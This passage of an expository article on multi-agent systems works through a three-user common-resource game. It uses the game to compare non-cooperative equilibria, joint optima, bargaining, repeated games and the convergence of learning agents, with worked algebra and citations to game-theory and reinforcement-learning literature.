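# Non-cooperative, cooperative and consensus-based models of multi-agent systems

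## The three kinds of model and a worked example

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers, called agents, whose choices affect one another's results. Agents may be robots in a warehouse, generators on a power grid, firms in a market or programs learning to play a video game. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists commonly sort their models of these systems into three kinds. In a non-cooperative game, each agent chooses for itself and, in the simplest version, the agents don't communicate. In a centrally solved cooperative problem, a single controller with complete information chooses everyone's actions. Dynamic models fall between these two. Their agents each know part of the situation, share some of what they know with their neighbours and work towards agreement over many rounds, often by repeated averaging (a consensus protocol).

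The division is useful, but it conflates what agents know with what they want. Agents may know everything about each other and still have opposed interests, and agents with identical interests may be unable to communicate. An example with three users of a common resource separates the two and needs only a few terms.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and optimum

An action is what an agent does at a given moment, and a strategy is its rule for choosing actions. A strategy is usually called a policy in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A payoff, or reward, is a number that measures how good the result is for one agent, and it generally depends on what all the agents do. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) formalizes these terms in the standard way, with a set of $n$ players, a set of strategies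 for each, and for each player $i$ a payoff function $p_i$ that assigns a number to every joint strategy $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$.

A joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In symbols, with $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$,

$$p_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge p_i(s_i', s_{-i})$$

for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i'$. A joint optimum is a joint strategy that maximises the sum of all payoffs, or equivalently their average. Apt and Schäfer call the sum social welfare and its maximiser a social optimum. Equilibrium is a matter of stability, and a stable outcome can be a poor one for everybody. The optimum concerns the total alone, and some player may have good reason to leave it.

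### Three users of a common resource

Three users draw amounts $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ from a resource of size 12, each choosing any amount from 0 to 12. User $i$ earns

$$u_i = x_i\,(12 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3).$$

The bracket is what remains after everyone has drawn, so a user's payoff is its own take multiplied by the remainder. Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli (2021), in *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games*, study the same game with a resource of size 1 and treat the remainder as the stock left for future use. The game is a version of the tragedy of the commons, in which people with free access to a shared resource overuse it. The formula also fits an older problem, which *Stochastic Dynamics in Game Theory* traces to Cournot in 1838. In that problem, firms selling the same good choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If the bracket is price minus unit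 cost, the three users are three firms.

To find the Nash equilibrium, take one user and hold the other two at a combined draw of $Y$. The user earns $x_i(12 - Y - x_i)$, whose slope in $x_i$ is $12 - Y - 2x_i$. The slope reaches zero at

$$x_i = \frac{12 - Y}{2},$$

so the best reply is to take half of whatever the others leave. In equilibrium all three users reply in this way at once. Writing $X$ for total use, so that $Y = X - x_i$, turns each condition into $x_i = 12 - X$. The right-hand side is the same for everyone, hence all three draw the same amount $x$, with $x = 12 - 3x$ and therefore $x = 3$. Total use is 9, the remainder is 3, and each user earns 9, which makes 27 in all. There is no other equilibrium: if total use reached 12 or more, any user with a positive draw would earn nothing or lose, and would do better with a smaller one.

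The joint optimum maximizes the sum of the three payoffs, $X(12 - X)$, which depends only on total use $X$ and peaks at $X = 6$ with a value of 36. With equal shares, each user draws 2 and earns 12.

Equal shares are only one way to reach 36. One user could draw all 6 and earn the whole 36 while the others got nothing. Gilles and colleagues call the social optimum unique, which is true of the total draw but not of how it is divided. A slightly different payoff also determines the division. *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (2025) has two players sharing a quantity $K$, each with payoff $\ln x_i + \ln(K - x_1 - x_2)$, the logarithm of the product above. Taking logarithms does not change which draw a player prefers, so the Nash equilibrium stays at $K/3$ each. But the sum of the logarithms falls steeply when anyone gets very little, and it has a single maximum, at $K/4$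 each. For three users and a resource of 12, maximizing the sum of the logarithms gives 2 each.

Suppose the users are at the equal split and one of them reconsiders how much to draw. The other two draw 4 between them, so its best reply is half of the remaining 8, or 4. Total use rises to 8 and the remainder falls to 4. The user who moved earns 16 instead of 12, and the other two each drop from 12 to 8.

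| Situation | Draws | Total use | Payoffs | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 9, 9, 9 | 27 |
| Joint optimum, equal shares | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 12, 12, 12 | 36 |
| One user leaves the equal split | 4, 2, 2 | 8 | 16, 8, 8 | 32 |

The user who makes that move knows the size of the resource, the payoff formula and the others' draws, and needs all three to work out that drawing 4 is best. Giving everyone full information would therefore not keep the users at 2 each.

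Users who give some weight to the group's total payoff draw less, but in this game they still draw more than the optimum. Apt and Schäfer define a game's selfishness level as the smallest fraction of social welfare that must be added to each player's own payoff for a social optimum to become a Nash equilibrium. For the tragedy of the commons, it is infinite. At a total use of 6, the sum of payoffs is flat, so a very small extra draw barely reduces it, while at the equal split the user's own payoff is still rising at a rate of 4 per unit. No finite weight on the group's total can offset that gain. If each user counts the group's total once on top of its own payoff, the equilibrium draw falls from 3 to 2.4; with a weight of ten, it is about 2.06. It reaches 2 only when users give their own payoffs no separate weight.

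The gap also widens as the number of users grows. Under the formulas in Gilles and colleagues, scaled up to a resource of 12, ten users in equilibrium would draw about 10.9 in total and earn about 11.9 between them. The optimum would still be a total use of 6, with combined earnings of 36.

### Decisions over time

The example is a single round. Learning algorithms mostly deal with decisions whose effects carry over into later rounds, and the usual model for these is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of algorithms with theoretical backing, define it by a tuple, which for $n$ agents can be written

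$$G = (N, S, A^1, \dots, A^n, P, R^1, \dots, R^n, \gamma).$$

Here $N$ is the set of agents, $S$ is the set of states, which all agents observe, and $A^i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$. The transition function $P$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action. $R^i$ is agent $i$'s reward for a transition. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The common resource example is a Markov game with only one state. In a richer version, the state would be the current stock, which shrinks with use and regrows. One user's draw today would then change the stock available to all three tomorrow.

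A policy $\pi^i$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over agent $i$'s actions. The value of a state to agent $i$ is its expected discounted reward from there on,

$$V^i_{\pi^i,\pi^{-i}}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R^i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right),$$

where $a_t$ is the joint action at time $t$ and $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the other agents' policies. The value depends on everyone's policy, and so the idea of a best policy for one agent makes sense only relative to what the others do. A Nash equilibrium of the Markov game is a set of policies from which no agent can raise its own value, in any state, by changing its policy alone. With finitely many states and actions at least one exists, and there may be several.

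If the three users repeat their game indefinitely with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a steady payoff of 9 has a value of 90 and a steady payoff of 12 has a value of 120. Each user still draws 3 in equilibrium, because policies of this kind depend only on the current state. The game has only one state, so users cannot respond to what anyone drew earlier.

With a single agent, the Markov game reduces to a Markov decision process, and the agent's problem becomes ordinary maximisation. Q-learning is a standard way to solve it without knowing the transition probabilities or the reward function beforehand. The agent keeps an estimate $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ of the discounted reward it can expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, having received reward $r$ and landed in state $s'$, it works out a target $g$, which is the reward plus the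 discounted estimate for the best action $b$ in the new state:

$$g = r + \gamma \max_{b} \hat{Q}(s', b).$$

It then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the target,

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(g - \hat{Q}(s,a)\bigr),$$

and the step size $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far.

Suppose two of the users always draw 2 and only the third is learning, choosing among whole numbers, with $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 0$ so that only the present round counts. The learner's estimate for drawing 4 starts at 0. Each time it draws 4 it earns 16, so the estimate rises to 8, then 12, then 14, approaching 16. The estimates for drawing 3 and 5 both approach 15, and the one for drawing 2 approaches 12, so the learner ends up drawing 4. For finite sets of states and actions, Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every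 action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof requires an environment whose rules don't change, but once the other two users also start learning, drawing 4 no longer reliably earns 16.

### Two published versions of the division

Zhang and colleagues sort learning arrangements by information structure, meaning "who knows what" during training and execution. In the first arrangement, a central controller can collect the agents' joint actions, rewards and observations, and can even design all their policies. In the second, agents exchange information only with their neighbours on a communication network, which may change over time. In the third, which is fully decentralised, agents exchange nothing explicitly and each acts on its own observations, though these can include the other agents' actions. *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement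 Learning for Control on Networks* (2026) draws a sharper contrast between the first and third, describing the first as one controller that sees the full state and the third as controllers that share nothing at any stage. Removing communication avoids its overhead, but makes coordination harder and loses guarantees of convergence.

These three arrangements are not defined by payoffs. Zhang and colleagues classify payoffs separately. In the cooperative setting, agents share a reward or aim at the average of their private rewards. In the competitive setting, their rewards sum to zero, and in the mixed setting, their rewards have no fixed relation. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses much the same division by payoffs as its main taxonomy. The same arrangement can occur with different kinds of payoff. For example, agents with conflicting rewards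 can have a central controller, but Zhang and colleagues remark that it then does little to simplify the analysis, because the agents' goals are still not aligned.

The second version is more recent and only superficially similar. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes federated, decentralised and non-cooperative learning. Federated agents typically train through a central server. Decentralised agents cooperate by exchanging parameters with their peers over a network. Non-cooperative agents each have a distinct reward that depends on everyone's actions. Federated and decentralised learning differ in the route that messages take, whereas the non-cooperative class is defined by incentives, so the classes can overlap. Three resource users with separate payoffs who send messages to their neighbours fit both the decentralised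 class, which allows "common and/or individual rewards", and the non-cooperative class. Three users who share one payoff and cannot communicate fit none of the classes well.

The federated server receives learned parameters or value estimates, averages them and sends the result back. It never receives the agents' raw experience, so it is also not a central controller with complete information. In the most common form, each agent also works in its own environment, so one agent's action does not affect another's reward. The three users, by contrast, draw on a single stock, so one user's action can affect the others' rewards.

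Other papers keep the two questions apart. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Optimization and Learning* (2024) first separates cooperative optimisation, which has a collective goal, from non-cooperative games, and then considers what each player can see. Players have access to all the others' decisions if there is a coordinator, but otherwise must estimate them from their neighbours' messages. Başar (2024), in *Dynamic Games with Networked Players and Learning Algorithms*, presents networked agents that pursue one averaged return and also networked players that each have their own loss function and look for a Nash equilibrium, so a network is compatible with either aim. In practice the two divisions tend to go together because, as Zhang and colleagues note, networked arrangements are more common where agents cooperate. This partly explains why the three-way division survives as shorthand.

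### What each model is for

In a non-cooperative game, each of the three users controls its own draw and nobody can enforce an agreement. The stable outcome is for each user to draw 3. A central controller would instead choose the draws with the highest total payoff, which are any three that add up to 6. The controller needs to know the payoff formula and be able to set all three draws. It also needs a rule, such as equal shares, for dividing the 6 among the users.

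The dynamic models in between deal with what the users can reach when each knows only part of the situation and learns the rest from its neighbours. The answer depends on what the messages are for. If the users exchange information to raise their average payoff, they are aiming at a total use of 6. They could instead use it to estimate one another's draws, and then each would make the best reply for itself. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) has a protocol of this second type, and warns that it only looks like a standard consensus protocol, because the averaging applies to the players' estimates and nothing pushes their actual decisions to agree. Three users who followed such a procedure successfully would learn each other's draws exactly and end at 3 each.

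## What makes a game cooperative or non-cooperative

Most game theorists now classify a game as cooperative or non-cooperative by whether the players can commit, rather than whether they can communicate. Three users who exchange messages and still end at 3 each are playing a non-cooperative game under this test. John Nash, who introduced the concept of a non-cooperative game, would have excluded them because he assumed that the players do not communicate.

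### From coalitions to commitment

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out game theory in a 1944 book. Two players with exactly opposed interests have nothing to agree on, so the book works out how each should play alone. In other games, von Neumann and Morgenstern expected players to form coalitions and assumed that the members would honour agreements made outside the rules of the game. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held when Nash received the Nobel prize, the economist Eric van Damme remarks that this left them with two distinct theories.

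In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) developed a theory without coalitions for any number of players and any payoffs. He assumed that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others", and proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random among their actions. In his cooperative games, players can communicate and form coalitions, which an umpire enforces. The two kinds of game therefore differ in both communication and enforcement, so a game in which players can communicate but have no umpire fits neither definition.

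John Harsanyi, who shared the prize with Nash, distinguished the two kinds of game by enforcement alone. At the seminar he said that players in cooperative games can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, which let them commit fully to a strategy, while players in non-cooperative games cannot. He called Nash's ban on communication needlessly restrictive because talking does not really help players reach a cooperative outcome when nobody can enforce their agreements. The Nobel Prize committee's background paper (2005) draws much the same distinction between cooperative theory, which starts from the binding agreements players could make, and non-cooperative theory, which starts from the strategies available to each player.

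### Four separate properties

Harsanyi's criterion concerns only whether agreements between agents can be enforced. Agents may also differ in whether they have the same payoff, can communicate, or hand all decisions to one party. The division into non-cooperative games, central control and consensus among neighbours combines these three properties with enforcement, so the table lists all four separately. In a team problem, all agents have the same payoff but may know different things. Cheap talk means messages that have no direct effect on payoffs and commit nobody to anything.

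| Model | Same payoff for all? | Communication? | Binding agreements? | One party decides for all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's non-cooperative game (1951) | Not in general | No | No | No |
| Team problem | Yes | Varies | Not needed to align interests | No |
| Coalitional game | Not in general | Yes | Yes, within each coalition | No |
| Game with cheap talk | Not in general | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated game | Not in general | Not required | No, but some agreements enforce themselves | No |
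| Central control | Either; the controller needs a single objective | With the controller | Not needed | Yes |
| Networked agents | Either | With neighbours only | Usually replaced by the assumption that agents follow the protocol | No |

"Cooperative" usually refers to shared payoffs in machine learning, to binding agreements in game theory, and to a central controller in the three-way division into non-cooperative, cooperative and consensus-based models.

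A company that programs all its networked robots to average their estimates needs no contract between them. If the robots belonged to independent owners, each owner could change its own robot's program, so the designer would have to ask whether following the original program was in each owner's interest.

### Talk without enforcement

Alger (1980), in *Equilibria Achieved with Communication*, studied the effect of communication alone by adding a round of messages before an ordinary game. Each player proposes an action for every player, and they have an agreement if all the proposals match. Everyone sees the messages and then acts. If breaking an agreement carries no penalty, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the game without messages. Payoffs depend only on the players' actions, so those actions must still be best replies to one another. Every equilibrium of the original game also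 remains an equilibrium, because players can ignore the messages.

Suppose the three users all promise to draw 2. A user who expects the other two to keep their promises earns the most by drawing 4. If all three reason this way, total use is 12 and everyone earns nothing. Draws of 3 each are the only ones that the users can expect of one another and have no reason to change.

Announcements in this game are uninformative because every user has a reason to announce a large draw, whatever it intends. Each user wants the others to draw less, and they would draw less if they expected that user to draw more.

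Harsanyi's remark about talk fits this game but is too strong for games with several equilibria, where players can use talk to settle on a better one. In the experiments in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* (2000), pairs of players who could not communicate gradually moved to an equilibrium that was worse for both, and non-binding messages shifted play towards the better one. How well the messages worked depended on the payoffs. The results support the game theorist Robert Aumann's argument that an agreement is fragile when each player wants the other to keep to it, whatever that player plans to do itself.

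A mediator can sometimes achieve more than open discussion can. Aumann introduced the relevant concept, correlated equilibrium, in 1974, and the game of chicken illustrates it. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the driver who chooses the row.

| | Other swerves | Other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
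| **Drive on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria without randomness, and in each, one driver swerves and the other drives on. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

A mediator could pick one of the three cells other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tell each driver only what that driver should do. A driver told to drive on knows that the other will swerve, so driving on gives 7 and swerving gives 6. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on. Swerving then gives an average of 4 and driving on gives 3.5, so both drivers obey. Without having promised anything, each driver expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, which is more than in the random equilibrium.

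In general, let $\mu(a)$ be the probability that the mediator recommends the joint action $a$. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \mu(a_i,a_{-i})\,\bigl[p_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - p_i(a_i',a_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0.$$

After hearing its own recommendation, no player can gain by disobeying it if the others obey theirs. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' recommendations are statistically independent. Alger's theorem rules out the drivers' gain because his messages are public and not random.

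The mediator is also limited to recommendations that neither driver has an incentive to disobey. Suppose it recommends that both swerve with probability 1/2, and that only the first or only the second swerve with probability 1/4 each. Each driver then expects a payoff of 5.25. Any larger probability on both swerving would tempt at least one driver to disobey, so the mediator cannot achieve the payoff of 6 each that the drivers would get if both always swerved.

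For the three resource users, a mediator gains nothing at all. Let the recommended draws be $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, with total $X$. A user told to draw $x_i$ must not gain by moving a little towards 3. Since the slope of its payoff is $12 - X - x_i$, the product $(3-x_i)(12-X-x_i)$ cannot be positive on average. Write $d_i = x_i - 3$ and $D = d_1+d_2+d_3$. Adding the three products gives

$$D^2 + d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2,$$

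whose average cannot be positive either. Squares are never negative, so every $d_i$ must be zero, and 3 each is the only advice that the users would follow.

### Contracts without a controller

A contract changes the result. Suppose the users agree to draw 2 each, and a court imposes a fine of 5 units of payoff on anyone who draws a different amount. A user who breaks the contract while the others keep it earns at most 16 − 5 = 11, which is less than the 12 it would earn by keeping it, so all three keep it. Each user still controls its own draw. The court has to observe the draws but does not need to know the payoff formula or decide how much anyone should take.

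Alger also analysed this case, with a penalty so severe that nobody would break an agreement. The equilibrium outcomes are then all those that give each player at least what the others cannot stop it from getting. In the resource game that minimum is zero, because two users can draw all 12 between them. A contract for 2 each qualifies, as does one that gives a single user 6 and the others nothing. Binding agreements therefore make the optimum possible, but they do not ensure that the users choose it, because remaining at 3 each is also an equilibrium.

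The lopsided contract depends on the threat that if a user refuses to sign, the others will exhaust the resource, even though they would then earn nothing themselves. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, reject such threats. In their model, players who leave a group expect the remaining members to act in their own interest, which may include splitting up further. Agreements are binding within each group, and the groups play non-cooperatively against one another. Groups can break up but cannot merge again.

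Under these rules, the contract for 2 each is safe with three users. If one user leaves and the other two stay together, the lone user and the pair each draw 4 and earn 16, which gives each member of the pair 8. Either member would then do better to leave as well, since three separate users earn 9 each. The first user can therefore expect only 9 from leaving, compared with 12 from staying. Two users who leave together would also end up with 9 each, because their pair would split too.

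The full agreement also fails with five users, by the same reasoning. Equal shares under it are worth 7.2 each. If one user leaves, the other four split into two pairs. Each of the three groups earns 9, so the lone user gets 9 and each member of a pair gets 4.5. The four do better in pairs than together, since a group of four would earn only 4 per member. The pairs hold together because if one broke up, the other would follow and everyone would end with 4. A user therefore gains by leaving the full agreement, and total use returns to 9.

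Ray and Vohra computed the outcomes for symmetric Cournot markets, which have the same payoffs as the resource game, with up to nine firms. With five to eight firms, every outcome is inefficient. With any other number, at least one outcome is efficient. These results count against economists' common assumption that fully informed parties who can sign binding contracts will exploit all the gains from cooperation, although the ban on merging groups limits how general the results are.

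### Repetition as a substitute for a court

An agreement is self-enforcing if each party wants to keep it when the others keep it. In a single round, the only such agreement among the three users is to draw 3 each. If the rounds repeat endlessly, other agreements can also be self-enforcing, because a user's draw in one round can affect what the rest do in later rounds.

Suppose that everyone follows this rule: draw 2 as long as all three have always drawn 2, and after any other draw, take 3 in every later round. With discount factor $\gamma$, keeping to 2 is worth

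$$12 + 12\gamma + 12\gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{12}{1-\gamma}.$$

The best way to break the agreement is to draw 4. It yields 16 once and 9 in each round after that, so keeping the agreement is at least as good if

$$\frac{12}{1-\gamma} \ge 16 + \frac{9\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives $12 \ge 16 - 7\gamma$, so $\gamma \ge 4/7$, or about 0.57. The punishment is credible because 3 each is an equilibrium of each round on its own, so no player gains by abandoning it alone.

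At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 120 and breaking it is worth 97. The agreement requires memory, which the users' policies lacked in the earlier repeated example, and a way to detect cheating. Cheating is easy to detect in this game because a user can divide its payoff by its own draw to find the remainder, and from that the total.

Less patient users can still achieve something. If all draw $x$, with $x$ between 2 and 3, a cheat gains $4(3-x)^2$ at once and then loses $3(x-1)(3-x)$ in every later round. Comparing the two as before shows that the smallest draw the threat can support is

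$$x = \frac{12-9\gamma}{4-\gamma}$$

for $\gamma$ up to 4/7. At $\gamma = 1/2$ this is about 2.14, and each user earns about 11.9, very close to the optimum.

In his Nobel lecture (2005), Aumann argues that repeated games can explain cooperation, trust, loyalty and revenge among players who maximise only their own payoffs. Repetition does not guarantee any of these, because drawing 3 in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the users are. But in the repeated game, talk can help them settle on the better equilibrium.

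In theory, a known final round undoes the agreement. Everyone draws 3 in that round, so nobody has anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Real players may not reason that far back. In an early experiment by Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood, two people played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation. They neither defected throughout nor cooperated reliably. As van Damme recounts in Kuhn and colleagues, Nash objected that the 100 rounds formed one long game, in which cooperating until the other defects is nearly an equilibrium. The three users' agreement is similarly close to an equilibrium. Over 100 rounds without discounting, keeping it earns each user 1,200, and the best deviation, cheating only in the last round, earns 1,204.

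### The Nash programme

A contract or a repeated game can support many agreements without determining which one the players will reach. Nash's 1951 paper proposed to find the agreement by modelling the negotiation as a larger non-cooperative game, in which each offer or threat is a move and the equilibrium gives the agreement. Economists call this the Nash programme. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, carried it out for two players and also derived the same solution from axioms, which are general properties that a solution ought to have.

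Suppose the three users negotiate by stating their demands at the same moment. If the demands add up to 6 or less, a court enforces them. Otherwise talks fail, and everyone draws 3 and earns 9. Demands of 2 each are an equilibrium, because a user who asks for more ends the talks and one who asks for less earns less. So is any other division of the 6 that gives each user at least 1.5, since 1.5 × 6 = 9, which is what each user earns if talks fail.

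Nash met the same difficulty with two players. He resolved it by making the limit slightly uncertain, so that a demand just over it might succeed. As the uncertainty approaches zero, only one agreement remains. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without agreement. For the three users, that product is largest when each gets 2. Later theorists obtained the same solution for two players who take turns making offers, with a small risk after each rejection that talks end permanently.

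Economists have since found negotiation procedures for most of the main cooperative solutions. Serrano (2020) lists procedures for the core (the payoffs that no group can improve on by itself) and the Shapley value (a division based on what each player contributes to groups), among others. The stable set, which von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed, is a conspicuous exception. Serrano finds only one early attempt at a procedure for it, in Harsanyi's (1974) *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition*.

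Not every such derivation is informative. An earlier survey, *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* (Serrano, 2004), describes a trivial procedure that works for any solution. If all players name the same payoffs from the solution, they receive them, and otherwise everyone gets a bad outcome. A useful derivation must use a negotiation that people might plausibly conduct. The programme also still needs enforcement, and Nash wrote that his model required "a sort of umpire" to hold players to their threats and bargains. His model explains what players will agree on when somebody enforces the result. Why they might keep an agreement that nobody enforces is explained by the repeated game.

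### One theory or two

Nash regarded non-cooperative games as more basic than cooperative ones. Harsanyi and Selten argued in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) that any cooperative game can be remodelled as a non-cooperative bargaining game, so a theory that picks one equilibrium in every non-cooperative game also solves every cooperative one. On this view, a cooperative solution is shorthand for the result of a negotiation that the analyst has not written out. Van Damme points out that writing out the negotiation turns a dispute over whether an outcome is reasonable into a dispute over whether the model has the right rules of negotiation, which is easier to settle.

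The case for keeping cooperative theory separate is that analysts often don't know the rules of the bargaining game, and small changes to them can change the answer. A bargaining model also yields a definite prediction only if it has a single equilibrium or the analyst has a convincing way to choose among several. An argument from axioms avoids both problems and applies to every negotiation that satisfies the axioms. Serrano is therefore reluctant to call bargaining models the "foundations" of cooperative solutions and thinks the axioms deserve the name more.

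Serrano also rejects enforcement as the dividing line. He argues that non-cooperative theory relies on outside enforcement too, since it assumes that the players' choices produce the stated outcome and that a legal system protects their property. He prefers to define cooperative theory as starting from a list of the payoffs each coalition can obtain, with no account of how it obtains them. His definition and Harsanyi's conflict less than they seem to, because Harsanyi classifies situations while Serrano classifies descriptions of them. For example, three users with an enforceable contract are in a cooperative situation by Harsanyi's test, but an analyst can still describe that situation either move by move or coalition by coalition.

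How much the shorter description loses depends on the problem. Its usual form is the characteristic function, which in the simplest case assigns each coalition a single number for its overall worth (Ray, *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*). If each group of users had its own reservoir, those numbers would be clear. With a shared resource, all three users together are worth 36, but a pair has no fixed worth. It gets nothing if the third user draws all 12, and 16 if the third user makes its best reply. The number assigned to the pair therefore depends on an assumption about how the third user will behave. It also matters whether players can transfer payoffs freely. *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2010) adds a bargaining procedure to ordinary strategic games and recovers the Shapley value when they can. When they cannot, the list of coalition payoffs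 may be inadequate even for standard models of trade.

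## Learning without communication in non-cooperative games

The equilibrium of 3 each came from algebra on the payoff formula. The users could improve on it only with a court or a memory of earlier rounds. Agents that learn by trial and error usually start without the formula, and in the strictest non-cooperative model they can't talk either. Whether they still reach an equilibrium depends on the game, the learning rule and what each agent can observe.

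### Independent learners

An independent learner applies a single-agent learning method to its own experience and treats the other agents as part of its environment. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Foundations and Modern Approaches* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes the version based on Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table of estimates $\hat{Q}^i(s,a^i)$ for its own actions only. At every step, it observes the state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it picks one at random to keep testing the alternatives. All agents act simultaneously, then each receives its own reward, sees the next state and updates its estimate by the usual Q-learning rule.

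The other agents' policies affect what this agent experiences. If agent $i$ takes action $a^i$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

$$P^i(s' \mid s,a^i) = \sum_{a^{-i}} P(s' \mid s,a^i,a^{-i}) \prod_{j\neq i}\pi^j(a^j \mid s),$$

and its expected reward is a similar average over what the others might do. As the others learn, their policies $\pi^j$ change, and both averages change with them, although the rules of the game stay the same. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary, and the convergence proof for Q-learning does not cover it.

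The resource game shows the effect. Suppose each of the three users first learned separately against two others who always draw 2, as in the earlier example. The three now play one another, using a step size of 1/2, never experimenting, and breaking ties in favor of the smaller draw.

| Round | Each user's draw | Expected payoff | Actual payoff | New estimate for that draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
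| 1 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | −15 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

After round 4, the users keep drawing 2 each, the joint optimum, because the payoff matches their estimate and no other draw looks better. But if one user tries 4 even once, the other two earn 8 instead of 12, and their estimates for drawing 2 fall to 10. They still expect 12 from drawing 3, so both switch to 3 in the next round.

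Albrecht and colleagues describe an analysis by Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010) of an idealised form of independent Q-learning, with infinitely small steps, in games with two players and two actions each. The algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium in some classes of game, but in others, such as the prisoner's dilemma, it can behave chaotically, with average rewards above those of the equilibrium. Independent learners often do well in practice, but Zhang and colleagues note that these learners may fail to converge outside a few special settings.

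### Best replies and gradients

Even users who know the payoff formula and see the previous round's total may fail to reach equilibrium. Suppose each user starts at zero use and then makes its best reply to what the others drew in the previous round. Since the others drew nothing, each user draws 6, which brings total use to 18 and gives each a payoff of $6 \times (12-18) = -36$. In the next round, each responds to the others' combined draw of 12 by dropping to 0, and the cycle starts again. Every user's average draw is 3, the equilibrium amount, but its average payoff is −18 instead of 9.

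The cycle depends on all the users moving at once. If they take turns instead, the first draws 6, the second 3 and the third 1.5. In the next round they draw 3.75, about 3.38 and about 2.44, and over further rounds each user's draw approaches 3.

Smaller steps also work. A user can follow the slope of its own payoff, which is $12 - X - x_i$, by changing its draw in each round according to

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \eta\,(12 - X - x_i),$$

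where $\eta$ is the step size. Write $d_i = x_i - 3$ for each user's distance from the equilibrium. The slope is then $-(d_1+d_2+d_3) - d_i$, and the three updates together are

$$d \leftarrow (I - \eta M)\,d, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 2 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If all three users are off by the same amount, $M$ multiplies the error by 4. If their errors add up to zero, $M$ leaves them unchanged. The eigenvalues of $M$ are therefore 4, 1 and 1. Each round multiplies the shared error by $1-4\eta$ and the differences between users by $1-\eta$. Both shrink only if these factors lie between −1 and 1, which requires $\eta < 0.5$.

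With $\eta = 0.1$, users who start at zero draw 1.2, then 1.92, then about 2.35, and approach 3. With $\eta = 0.6$, they jump to 7.2 each, fall back to zero, and repeat. The best reply equals a gradient step with $\eta = 0.5$, because $x_i + \tfrac12(12 - X - x_i)$ is half of what the others leave. At that step size, the shared error changes sign every round and never shrinks.

With $n$ users the largest eigenvalue is $n+1$, so the bound becomes $2/(n+1)$. Ten users would have to keep their steps below about 0.18, and without communication they have no obvious way to agree on this limit.

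In some games, simultaneous gradient steps fail to converge however small they are. Suppose one player chooses $x$ and earns $xy$, while the other chooses $y$ and earns $-xy$. The equilibrium is $x=y=0$. Each simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $1+\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so play spirals outwards.

The eigenvalue test also applies to policies with many parameters. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, use it for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where simultaneous policy gradients can cycle forever. They penalise each agent for deviating from a reference policy, and prove that a large enough penalty makes all the relevant eigenvalues positive, so learning converges locally. The reference policy need not be an equilibrium, but a larger penalty moves the result closer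 to it and further from the true equilibrium. The method also guides all agents with a common model of the game, which users who cannot communicate would lack.

### Uncoupled rules

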